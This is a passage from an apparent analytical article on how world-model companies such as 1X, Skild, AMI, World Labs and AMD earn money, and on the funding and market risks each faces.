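Robot makers sell a world model as part of the robot. 1X had been taking orders for NEO since October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned the first deliveries to American homes for 2026. The world model it announced in January was an update to the robot's software and was not priced separately. Customers pay for chores such as cleaning dishes and folding shirts, and have no reason to care whether the robot generates a video before it acts. Similarly, Waymo's passengers and the carmakers that license Wayve's software are paying for driving.

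This Week in Robotic Learning's *The General Purpose World Model Labs* argues that world models matter to robotics because they promise cheap, plentiful data, which is hard and expensive to collect in the real world. A robot maker will therefore pay an outside supplier no more for simulated practice than it would cost to have people steer the robot by remote control. It will want a discount as long as the sim-to-real gap makes an hour of simulated practice worth less than a real one. Free models such as Cosmos push the price down further.

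The robotics company Skild was already earning money from software alone. It sells its "Brain" to run many types of robot. Sacra reports that Skild said in January 2026 its revenue had reached about $30 million within months, from customers in security, construction, delivery, warehouses and factories. That is little compared with AMI's billion dollars, but each robot Skild's software controls also sends back data about what worked, which helps improve the next version. AMI will have no such data until a partner lets its models control something.

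Few companies planned to make their money by selling a world model. *From Words to Worlds* (Shimel, 2026), an August trade report, names eleven competing groups, including the self-driving companies Waymo, Wayve and Waabi, but still devotes a chapter to whether a market for world models exists. The self-driving companies don't need one as long as there is a market for driverless vehicles.

### What could go wrong for each

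AMI's research could take longer than its investors will wait. If the money runs out before its models work well, AMI would have to raise more with little revenue to show. LeCun's reputation made the first round easy, but a second will probably depend on a working robot or factory controller. Until then, AMI has the advantage of not having to please customers, so it can drop an idea that fails without breaking anybody's software.

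World Labs could find out quickly whether people wanted its product, but it had to sell enough 3D scenes to pay for its research while larger companies gave comparable tools away. AMD's offer removed that pressure before it was clear whether World Labs could sell enough.

1X's sales will be weak evidence of whether predicting video is the right way to control a robot. The company could have an excellent world model and still fail because NEO is too expensive or too slow, or because people don't want a robot with cameras in their homes. It could also succeed with a different kind of policy, as many of its competitors are trying to do.

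Google and NVIDIA can fund world models from other income for as long as they choose. This protects the research from impatient investors and fickle customers, but executives could still decide to stop funding it. Li's team at AMD is now in the same position. Meta was also rich enough to support LeCun's work indefinitely, but it closed the robotics group at its FAIR laboratory, a decision he called a strategic mistake in the January interview, and had turned towards language models by the time he left.
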